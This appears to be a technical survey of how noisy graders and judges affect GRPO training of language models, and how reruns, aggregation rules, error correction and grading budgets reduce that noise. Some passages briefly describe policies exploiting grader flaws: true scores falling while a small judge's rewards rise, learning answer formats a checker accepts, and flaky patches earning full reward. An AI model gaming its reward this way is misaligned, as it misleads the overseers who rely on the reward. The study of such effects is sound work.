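Reversing a whole group turns each reward r into 1−r and each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1−2e)A, which is 0.8A when e is 10%. The average update still points in the right direction if e is below one half. A uniform group stays uniform when reversed. Reversing single outputs at a 10% rate changes the ranking within groups and makes 57% of all-correct groups of eight non-uniform.

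With whole-group noise, Qwen3 8B's score over the last two evaluations was within one point of the clean result at rates up to 20%, about two points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The evidence that whole-group and single-output noise have different effects is weaker, because most single-output settings had only one or two training runs and the validation set had only 90 problems. Every run also kept a fixed penalty for badly formatted answers, so some of the training signal was never noisy.

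Flaky verdicts usually affect single outputs, which does more harm here than failing a whole group. If a broken machine that fails everything grades a whole group, all the rewards are 0 and the policy only loses a comparison. If it grades just one output of the group, that output may get an advantage of −2.65. Reruns can therefore be arranged so that one machine grades all eight outputs in the first run, a second machine grades them all in the next, and so on. Each output still gets runs on several machines, and no output gets a worse set of machines than the others. Each machine needs enough capacity to run eight graders at once, or the arrangement will itself cause timeouts.

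Plesner and colleagues redrew these errors each time, but real judges' errors may follow patterns that the policy can learn. When a small language model, Qwen3 4B, judged by predicting the test results instead of running the tests, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final true score was 0.869.

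### Graded scores

When a judge gives a score instead of a pass or fail, noise can push an output to the wrong side of the group's mean. GRPO then discourages an above-average output or encourages a below-average one. Zheng and colleagues calculate how often the sign of the advantage is right for an output whose true score is one standard deviation from the group's mean:

P(correct sign) = Φ( √SNR / √(1 − 1/G) )

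Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, G is the group size, and SNR is the variance of the true scores within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

If the two variances are equal and the group has eight outputs, the sign is right 86% of the time. Averaging four independent runs divides the error variance by four and raises the SNR to 4, so the sign is right 98% of the time. For an output closer to the mean, at half a standard deviation, averaging raises the rate from 70% to 86%.

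These gains depend on the errors changing between runs, so averaging does not remove the effects of wording that Zheng and colleagues found in their study of travel plans. For one trip with three travellers, changing only the order in which the plan discussed them raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

Across all three judges in the study, the variance between wordings averaged 1.10 and the variance between exact repeats averaged 0.42 for medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers. If the first figure includes the second, about 0.68 comes from the wording itself, and four runs would reduce the total to about 0.79. Starting from an SNR of 1, the chance of a correct sign would rise from 86% to about 90%, not 98%.

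Changing how the judge works can remove some of the error that remains after reruns. Zheng and colleagues had the judge assess each traveller's satisfaction separately, then combined the results using weights fixed in advance. A policy trained on this reward scored 7.07 for group satisfaction, compared with 6.50 for one trained on the judge's overall scores.

### Errors that a group shares

The eight outputs in a group answer the same question, so a grader may make the same mistake on all of them. If the correct answer is a fraction and the answer checker can't read fractions, every correct output fails. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) looked for such shared errors in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote all the answers, and simple answer-checking programs graded them.

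The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). Eight outputs therefore provide as much information about the checker's error rate as 1.7 independent ones, by the formula for correlated runs. The correlation depended strongly on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

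Xin acknowledges that these figures combine tasks of different difficulty, which alone can produce a correlation. If the checker is wrong on 10% of outputs for half the tasks and 90% for the other half, the correlation over the whole set is 0.64 even if the errors within each task are independent. Xin also calculated the correlation from the programs' verdicts rather than the study's human labels, which makes it harder to tell a checker's mistakes from the policy's wrong answers.

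An error that affects every output in a group gives them all the same verdict, so the policy learns nothing from the group but isn't misled. About 65% of groups had uniform verdicts under each checker, although many of these probably came from very easy or very hard tasks. Replacing one checker with another changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. The harm is greater when the error misses one output. If seven correct outputs give a fraction that the checker rejects and the eighth gives a decimal that it accepts, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the policy learns to write decimals.

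These errors are stable, so reruns can't remove them. Xin argues that adding more checkers to a majority vote wouldn't help either. That is true if the checkers share the weakness, but a checker that can read fractions would correct the whole group at once. Xin's remedy relies on this, as it picks the most accurate checker for each form of answer. It covered only 56% of the human-labelled answers and was right on 97.1% of those, but Xin chose the checkers using the same labels.

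### Leaving disputed outputs out

When runs disagree about an output, a combining rule can give it an advantage of zero instead of forcing a verdict, so that the output has no direct effect on the policy. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) did this with two different judges. When their ratings of an answer differed by more than a set amount, the system replaced the answer's reward with the mean reward of the undisputed answers in its group.

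In the medical experiments, averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a policy that scored 0.307 on HealthBench, a test of health advice. Using only the better of the two judges produced a score of 0.338. Neutralizing the roughly 5% of answers with the largest disagreements raised the score with both judges to 0.347. Because these were different judges rather than reruns of one, their disagreements may have involved stable differences in judgment.

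The method carries over easily to reruns. With three runs, an output could count as a pass if it passes all three, as a failure if it fails all three, and as disputed otherwise. For the strict and lenient graders, this would give:

| Outputs | Pass | Disputed | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, either grader | 85.7% | 14.2% | 0.01% |
| Wrong, strict grader | 0.1% | 27.0% | 72.9% |
| Wrong, lenient grader | 21.6% | 72.0% | 6.4% |

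With the strict grader, both kinds of error almost disappear, and most outputs still get a verdict. In the example of eight correct outputs, only 0.006% of groups would remain non-uniform. The method suits the lenient grader poorly. If half the outputs are correct to begin with, most of the disputed ones are wrong, and neutralizing them discards the evidence that worst-of-3 uses. The method also does little to discourage a patch with a race condition. If the patch passes 90% of runs, it almost always gets full reward or a neutral result, so the policy hardly ever gets a penalty for writing it.

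To give disputed outputs an advantage of zero, the replacement reward has to be the mean reward of the undisputed outputs. A fixed reward of 0.5 would give a disputed output an advantage of −2.65 if the other seven outputs in its group passed. Liu and colleagues calculate the standard deviation after the replacement, which gives the undisputed outputs more weight. If two outputs pass, two fail and four are disputed, the four undisputed outputs get advantages of ±1.41 instead of ±1. Training should skip a group with no undisputed outputs, because it has no mean to use as the replacement.

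### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows the grader's error rates, it can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average. El Mansouri and colleagues use a standard correction for noisy labels:

corrected reward = (r − false-pass rate) / J

For one run of the strict grader, the corrected reward is 1.06 for a pass and −0.12 for a failure. These values make the average corrected reward 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. When a team combines several runs, the correction needs the error rates of the combined verdict.

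In standard GRPO, this correction alone has no effect. It shifts and stretches all the rewards in a group equally, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes both changes. The correction therefore has to change the normalization step too. El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards and then divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. To get this estimate, they subtract the variance due to grading errors from the variance of the corrected rewards.

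On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-0.6B with artificial noise in the rewards reached 75.7% accuracy without correction and 77.9% with the full method, compared with 78.4% for error-free rewards. With two real reward models as graders, the full method raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% and from 72.4% to 75.2%.

In the same experiments, the researchers also corrected the rewards without changing the divisor. Apart from chance, this should have given the same results as no correction, but with one of the reward models accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be as large as the reported improvements.

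In versions of GRPO without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. If the error rates are the same for all tasks, as in these experiments, this is equivalent to weighting the reward more heavily relative to the KL penalty. That might explain why one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, did better with corrected noisy rewards (71.0%) than with error-free ones (65.7%).

The correction also doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. In the group of eight correct outputs with one false failure, the full method gives the wrongly failed output an advantage of −2.67, almost the same as without the correction. Correction restores the average strength of the training signal but leaves the noise from individual wrong verdicts, which reruns can reduce.

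Unlike reruns, the correction needs labelled outputs to measure the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems for this and inserted mistakes into half of the correct answers. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than inserted ones, in which case the measured false-pass rate would be too low.

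## Spending a grading budget

Grading every output k times takes up to k times the resources of grading it once. That may matter little if writing an output takes far more resources than checking it. In the *LEGO-RL* runs, grading took only 36 of the 920 seconds per attempt, so grading each output twice more in sequence would have added about 8% to the total time.

Asking a language-model judge for several verdicts in a single call saves money because the input text is paid for only once. Lail and Markham asked for eight scores this way, which cost about five times as much as one. At the same prices, three scores would cost about 2.1 times as much as one.

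Delay can be a bigger problem than compute, because in synchronous training the policy can't update until the last verdict arrives. Suppose one grading run in 1,000 hangs until a ten-minute time limit ends it. With 512 outputs per batch, at least one run hangs in 40% of training steps if each output is graded once, and in 78% if each is graded three times. Majority-of-3 can avoid most of these delays if the system starts all three runs at once and moves on as soon as two agree.

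A slow grader can take up most of the training time even with one run per output. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one policy with each of two versions of a small answer checker. Training took 18.71 hours with the version that gave its verdict directly and 53.73 hours with the version that wrote out an analysis first. The two policies performed about equally well.

### Stopping once the reward is certain

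Often the last runs can't change the reward. Two matching verdicts decide majority-of-3, the first failure decides worst-of-3, and the first pass decides retry-until-pass. If a system grades one run at a time and stops at that point, an output with pass probability q needs on average

- 2 + 2q(1−q) runs under majority-of-3
- 1 + q + q² runs under worst-of-3
- 1 + (1−q) + (1−q)² runs under retry-until-pass

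Mean-of-3 always needs all three verdicts, because each one changes the average. The table applies these formulas to the strict and lenient graders from earlier. Both fail 5% of correct outputs, but the strict grader passes 10% of wrong outputs and the lenient one passes 60%.

| Rule | Correct output | Wrong output, strict grader | Wrong output, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-of-3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
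| Majority-of-3 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.48 |
| Worst-of-3 | 2.85 | 1.11 | 1.96 |
| Retry-until-pass, up to 3 | 1.05 | 2.71 | 1.56 |

Worst-of-3 therefore needs more grading runs as the policy improves. With the strict grader, it averages 1.3 runs per output when 10% of outputs are correct and 2.7 when 90% are, while majority-of-3 stays between 2.1 and 2.2.

Early stopping saves much more when k is large. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* points out that systems that check every candidate proof 64 times can use thousands of model calls on one olympiad problem. If a flawed proof passes 60% of checks, a system that stops at the first failure rejects it after 2.5 checks on average. A correct proof that passes 99% of checks still needs about 47 on average, and running them one after another would be very slow. Running the checks in batches of eight limits the wait to eight rounds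 and raises the flawed proof's average to only about 8 checks.

With a judge, early stopping can save as much as the discount for shared input. Majority-of-3 with early stopping needs about 2.1 separate full-price calls on average for a correct output, and getting all three verdicts in a single call also costs about 2.1 times as much as getting one. The single call is faster and logs three verdicts for every output.

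### More reruns or more outputs

A team could also spend the money on more outputs. Suppose that it grades G outputs for a task k times each and uses mean-of-k. Let σ_b² be the variance of q between outputs, and σ_w² the average of q(1−q), which is the variance between runs on the same output. The variance of the average reward is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / G

If writing an output costs c_o and grading it once costs c_g, a budget B pays for G = B / (c_o + k·c_g) outputs. Substituting this for G gives

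(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) × (c_o + k·c_g) / B

Only two terms of this product depend on k. One is k·σ_b²·c_g, which grows with k, and the other is σ_w²·c_o/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

k = (σ_w/σ_b) × √(c_o/c_g)

It is worth rerunning the grader more times when it is noisy, when the outputs differ little in quality, or when outputs are expensive. The best k does not depend on the budget, so a team with more money should buy more outputs and keep k the same. The table is for the case where half the outputs are correct.

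| Grader | Correct outputs pass | Wrong outputs pass | σ_b | σ_w | Best k if an output costs 20 grading runs | Best k if it costs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 95% | 0 | 0.475 | 0.154 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Strict grader | 95% | 10% | 0.425 | 0.262 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Lenient grader | 95% | 60% | 0.175 | 0.379 | 9.7 | 2.2 |
| Noisy judge | 80% | 40% | 0.200 | 0.447 | 10 | 2.2 |

A best k below 1 means the team should grade each output once. The exact value of k rarely matters. For the test suite at a cost ratio of 20, one run and two runs are within 0.3% of each other, and three runs need about 3% more compute for the same variance. For the noisy judge, one run needs 2.8 times as much compute as ten, but five runs need only 11% more than ten.

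The formula assumes independent runs and applies only to mean-of-k, because under majority-of-k and worst-of-k the average reward changes with k. It gives the variance of an average reward, which approximates the noise in the policy's update only if outputs with high and low rewards affect the policy about equally strongly. It also assumes that advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation. With that division, averaging can add noise to groups whose rewards should be uniform, so the formula overstates the benefit of reruns.

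The 1/G term is only approximate in small groups. For Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a variance proportional to (n−1)/n², where n is the number of outputs in the group. With eight outputs, (n−1)/n² is 0.109, while 1/n is 0.125.

Correlated runs lower the best k. If the verdicts on outputs of the same class have correlation ρ, a fraction ρ of σ_w² doesn't average out, so it should be added to σ_b². For the noisy judge at a cost ratio of 20, the best k falls from 10 to 7.7 when ρ is 0.1 and to 3.8 when ρ is 0.5.

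Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, reach a related result for REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method. They fix the budget for reward labels and treat outputs as free. If noise variance is inversely proportional to the spending on each label, as it is when a team averages independent verdicts, their bound on the added noise is the same for 100 outputs graded three times and 300 graded once. But using 300 outputs also averages out more of the differences between outputs, so grading each output more than once is worthwhile only when outputs also cost something. They also show that if some noise remains however much is spent on each label, it is better to buy the cheapest labels and grade more outputs, and that grading more outputs does not remove a systematic bias in the reward.

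Reruns also help only with the part of the reward that they repeat. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a planning model with a reward that averages a single pass-or-fail result and a score estimated from K samples. A larger K makes the score steadier but doesn't affect the single result, which adds 0.0225 to the variance of the reward if it passes 90% of the time.

A fair comparison of the other rules uses the total compute each needs to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is proportional to J, so the number of outputs needed is proportional to the variance of the reward divided by J². The next table uses the same assumptions, a cost ratio of 20 and early stopping wherever a rule allows it.

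| Rule | Compute needed, strict grader | Compute needed, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-of-3 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Majority-of-3 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Worst-of-3 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
| Retry-until-pass, up to 3 | 1.32 | 5.4 |

With a fairly accurate grader, the best rule saves 18%. With the lenient one, worst-of-3 and mean-of-3 each save about half.

Sampling more outputs also raises the chance that at least one is correct, a benefit that a variance formula leaves out. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight outputs has a 34% chance of containing a correct one, and a group of 16 has a 56% chance. Regrading the same outputs doesn't change these odds. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) experiments, the best number of outputs per problem rose steadily with the compute budget, on both easy and hard problems.

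### Evidence from labelling and from answer checking

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied the same choice in *Get Another Label?* (2008), long before GRPO. They asked whether someone training a classifier with unreliable labels should get a new labelled example or a second label for an old one. In 12 datasets, they flipped labels at random so that each label they acquired was correct with a fixed probability.

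Whether repeated labels or new examples helped more depended on how noisy the labels were. On a mushroom dataset, repeated labels did better when labels were 60% accurate and the classifier already had 100 examples, even though new examples cost nothing beyond their labels. New examples did better when labels were 80% accurate and there were only 50 examples. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60% accurate, taking the majority of five labels per example beat using single labels on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other.

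Sheng and colleagues also tried keeping both labels for an example, weighted by the votes, which resembles mean-of-k. At 60% accuracy this did at least as well as a majority vote and usually better, but at 80% it had no advantage. These results agree with the formula, in which noisy verdicts and expensive examples favour repetition. But they come from supervised learning with artificial noise, where a classifier keeps its examples. A GRPO system usually discards an output after one or a few updates, so a better label has fewer chances to improve training.

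Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied the choice for a model answering questions after training. It could write many solutions and pick the most common answer, or write fewer and have a language model check each one several times. With S solutions and V checks of each, they measured cost as

S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. For their fine-tuned checker λ was 2, so a single check cost twice as much as a solution.

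With Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, checking solutions needed eight times as much compute to match picking the most common answer, and 128 times as much to beat that method's best result by 3.8%. When checks take this much compute, it would also be better to use few reruns in training. By the formula above, the noisy judge's best k falls from 10 to 1.6 when a check takes as much compute as generating two solutions.

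As the budget C grew, the best number of solutions rose as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, it was best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. In the training formula, the best k doesn't grow with the budget. This is probably because a system that must choose one answer has more chances to pick a wrong one as the number of candidates grows, while a training update averages over all its outputs.

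Improving the checker was often a better use of the budget than running it again. A fine-tuned checker needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute to reach the same performance. In Lail and Markham's tests, adding one sentence that told the judge what to look for raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by three percentage points at almost no cost. When both models scored each answer eight times, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini with that sentence matched the full model without it, at about a quarter of the price.

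### Rerunning only some outputs

A team could save money by rerunning only the verdicts it has reason to doubt. But choosing which outputs to rerun by their verdict can skew the rewards, because only one kind of error can then be corrected. For example, rerunning only the outputs that failed can correct wrong fails but not wrong passes. Early stopping doesn't have this problem because it skips only runs that can't change the reward.

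The table shows this for the strict grader. A selected output gets up to two more runs, and its final verdict is the majority of the three.

| Outputs rerun | False failures | False passes | J | Average runs, 20% correct | Average runs, 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 0.850 | 1 | 1 |
| Failures only | 0.5% | 10.9% | 0.886 | 1.81 | 1.28 |
| Passes only | 5.2% | 1.9% | 0.929 | 1.35 | 1.84 |
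| All | 0.7% | 2.8% | 0.965 | 2.16 | 2.11 |

Rerunning failures recovers correct outputs that were wrongly failed but, like retry-until-pass, never detects incorrect outputs that passed by luck. Rerunning passes has the opposite bias. It takes few extra gradings early in training, when few outputs pass, and for this grader it achieves most of the gain in J from a full majority vote.

A third option is to rerun the grader only on an output whose verdict differs from all the others in its group. Standard GRPO gives these outputs the largest advantages, so a wrong verdict on them does the most damage. In the earlier example of eight correct outputs, rechecking only a lone failure lowers the share of non-uniform groups from 14.9% to 1.6% and takes an average of 0.28 extra runs per group. Using majority-of-3 for every output lowers the share to 0.9% but takes 8.3 extra runs.

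This saving also introduces bias, because an output's reward now depends on the other outputs graded with it. A patch that passes 70% of runs has an average reward of 0.85 if the other seven outputs pass and 0.64 if they fail. On hard tasks, the rechecks fall on the rare successes that the policy most needs to learn from. A recheck overturns only 0.25% of these successes if correct outputs pass 95% of runs, but 9% if they pass 70%.

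Choosing tasks by a flake rate measured beforehand avoids these biases under mean-of-k, because the current verdicts play no part and every output in a group gets the same number of runs. Adding a run to an output that already has k of them lowers the variance of its reward by

q(1−q) / [k(k+1)]

A third run on an output with a 10% flake rate therefore removes three times as much variance as a second run on one with a 1% flake rate. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses a similar principle to distribute outputs between tasks, giving leftover outputs one at a time to the tasks where they reduce variance most. Under majority-of-k, however, giving flaky tasks more runs would make their grading more forgiving of race conditions than the grading of other tasks.

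Sheng and colleagues found that always adding the next label to the example with the most evenly split labels did worse in the long run than giving every example the same number of labels. Most of the labels went to a few examples, and examples with unanimous but wrong labels never got another. If reruns were chosen by disagreement between verdicts, they would concentrate in the same way on outputs with q = 0.5.

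A better signal was the probability that the current majority would be overturned. With no prior knowledge of q, this is 31% after a 2–1 split, 6% after three matching verdicts, and practically zero after a 600–400 split. Combining it with the classifier's uncertainty about the example raised average accuracy across the 12 datasets from 73.7% to 79.5%. Such signals may be less useful for judges. In Lail and Markham's tests, the spread of a small judge's scores only weakly predicted its mistakes (0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and using a larger model where the spread was high did no better than averaging with the added sentence.

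### A second checker for rejected answers

*TinyV* is the closest measured case to rerunning failures during training, although its second verdict comes from a different checker. Xu and colleagues started with a rule-based program that compares mathematical answers with a key. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by the program were correct. A manual review of 200 of these found that the models were wrong about one. Most of the program's errors came from wording, formatting or notation, so they were stable and reruns would not have corrected them.

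Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recognize such answers and called it only when the program rejected an answer. This added 6% to the time per training step. They then trained two policies with GRPO on 5,000 questions prone to these errors.

| Policy and benchmark | Rule-based program alone | With second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four benchmarks | 51.8% | 54.5% |
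| Qwen2.5-7B, answers that are hard to check | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of four benchmarks | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answers that are hard to check | 62.7% | 69.1% |

Much of the average gain comes from Xu and colleagues' own benchmark of hard-to-check answers. On the other three benchmarks, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +4.8 points. They also chose training questions that had produced false failures, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a more ordinary set of questions.

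A second checker that sees only rejections can add false passes but never remove them. If the program never passed wrong answers and the second checker passed 5% of them, the false-pass rate would rise from 0 to 5%. Gupta and Joshi note that Xu and colleagues don't report this rate. They also describe a similar combination of program and model that gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time, so the 6% figure depends on having a very small checker. Another method in their survey uses less compute by sending only about 10% of rejections to a small model. It uses the results to estimate the false-failure rate and corrects the training update for it.

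### One batch

In this example, the strict grader grades a batch of 64 tasks with eight outputs each. The policy always solves 16 tasks, never solves another 16, and writes four correct and four wrong outputs for each of the remaining 32. Writing an output uses 20 units and a grading run uses one, so the batch uses 10,752 units when each output is graded once.

| Plan | Extra runs | Extra cost | Non-uniform groups among the 32 that should be uniform | Wrong verdicts among 256 outputs in mixed groups |
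|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 0 | 0 | 14.5 | 19 |
| Recheck lone dissenters | 20 | 0.2% | 5.5 | 19 |
| Recheck lone dissenters, and use majority-of-3 for all outputs in other non-uniform groups | 352 | 3.3% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Majority-of-3 for every output | 582 | 5.4% | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The first 20 extra runs bring by far the most benefit per run, since they remove nine groups that would have trained the policy only on noise. The third plan then uses most of its runs on the mixed groups, where correct verdicts matter most. Its 352 runs take the same resources as 17 more outputs, which would enlarge the batch by only 3%. It also does slightly better on the uniform groups than majority-of-3 for every output, because it doesn't regrade a group when all eight verdicts match.

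The plan's main weakness is that it doesn't recheck groups whose verdicts all match. If the only correct output in a group of eight fails its first run, all eight verdicts are failures and it is never rechecked, whereas majority-of-3 would correct its verdict 90% of the time. The plan also gives nearly full reward to a patch with an occasional race condition. If the patch passes 90% of runs and everything else in its group passes, its average reward would be 0.98. A team that wants to penalize such patches should use the extra runs to recheck passes and require every run to succeed.

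With the noisy judge, it is better to use the same 10,752 units on fewer outputs with more grading runs each, provided that the training method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Ten runs on each of 358 outputs would give an average reward with 64% less variance than one run on each of 512. Five runs on each of 430 outputs would reduce the variance by 60% and keep 72 more outputs in the batch than ten runs would.
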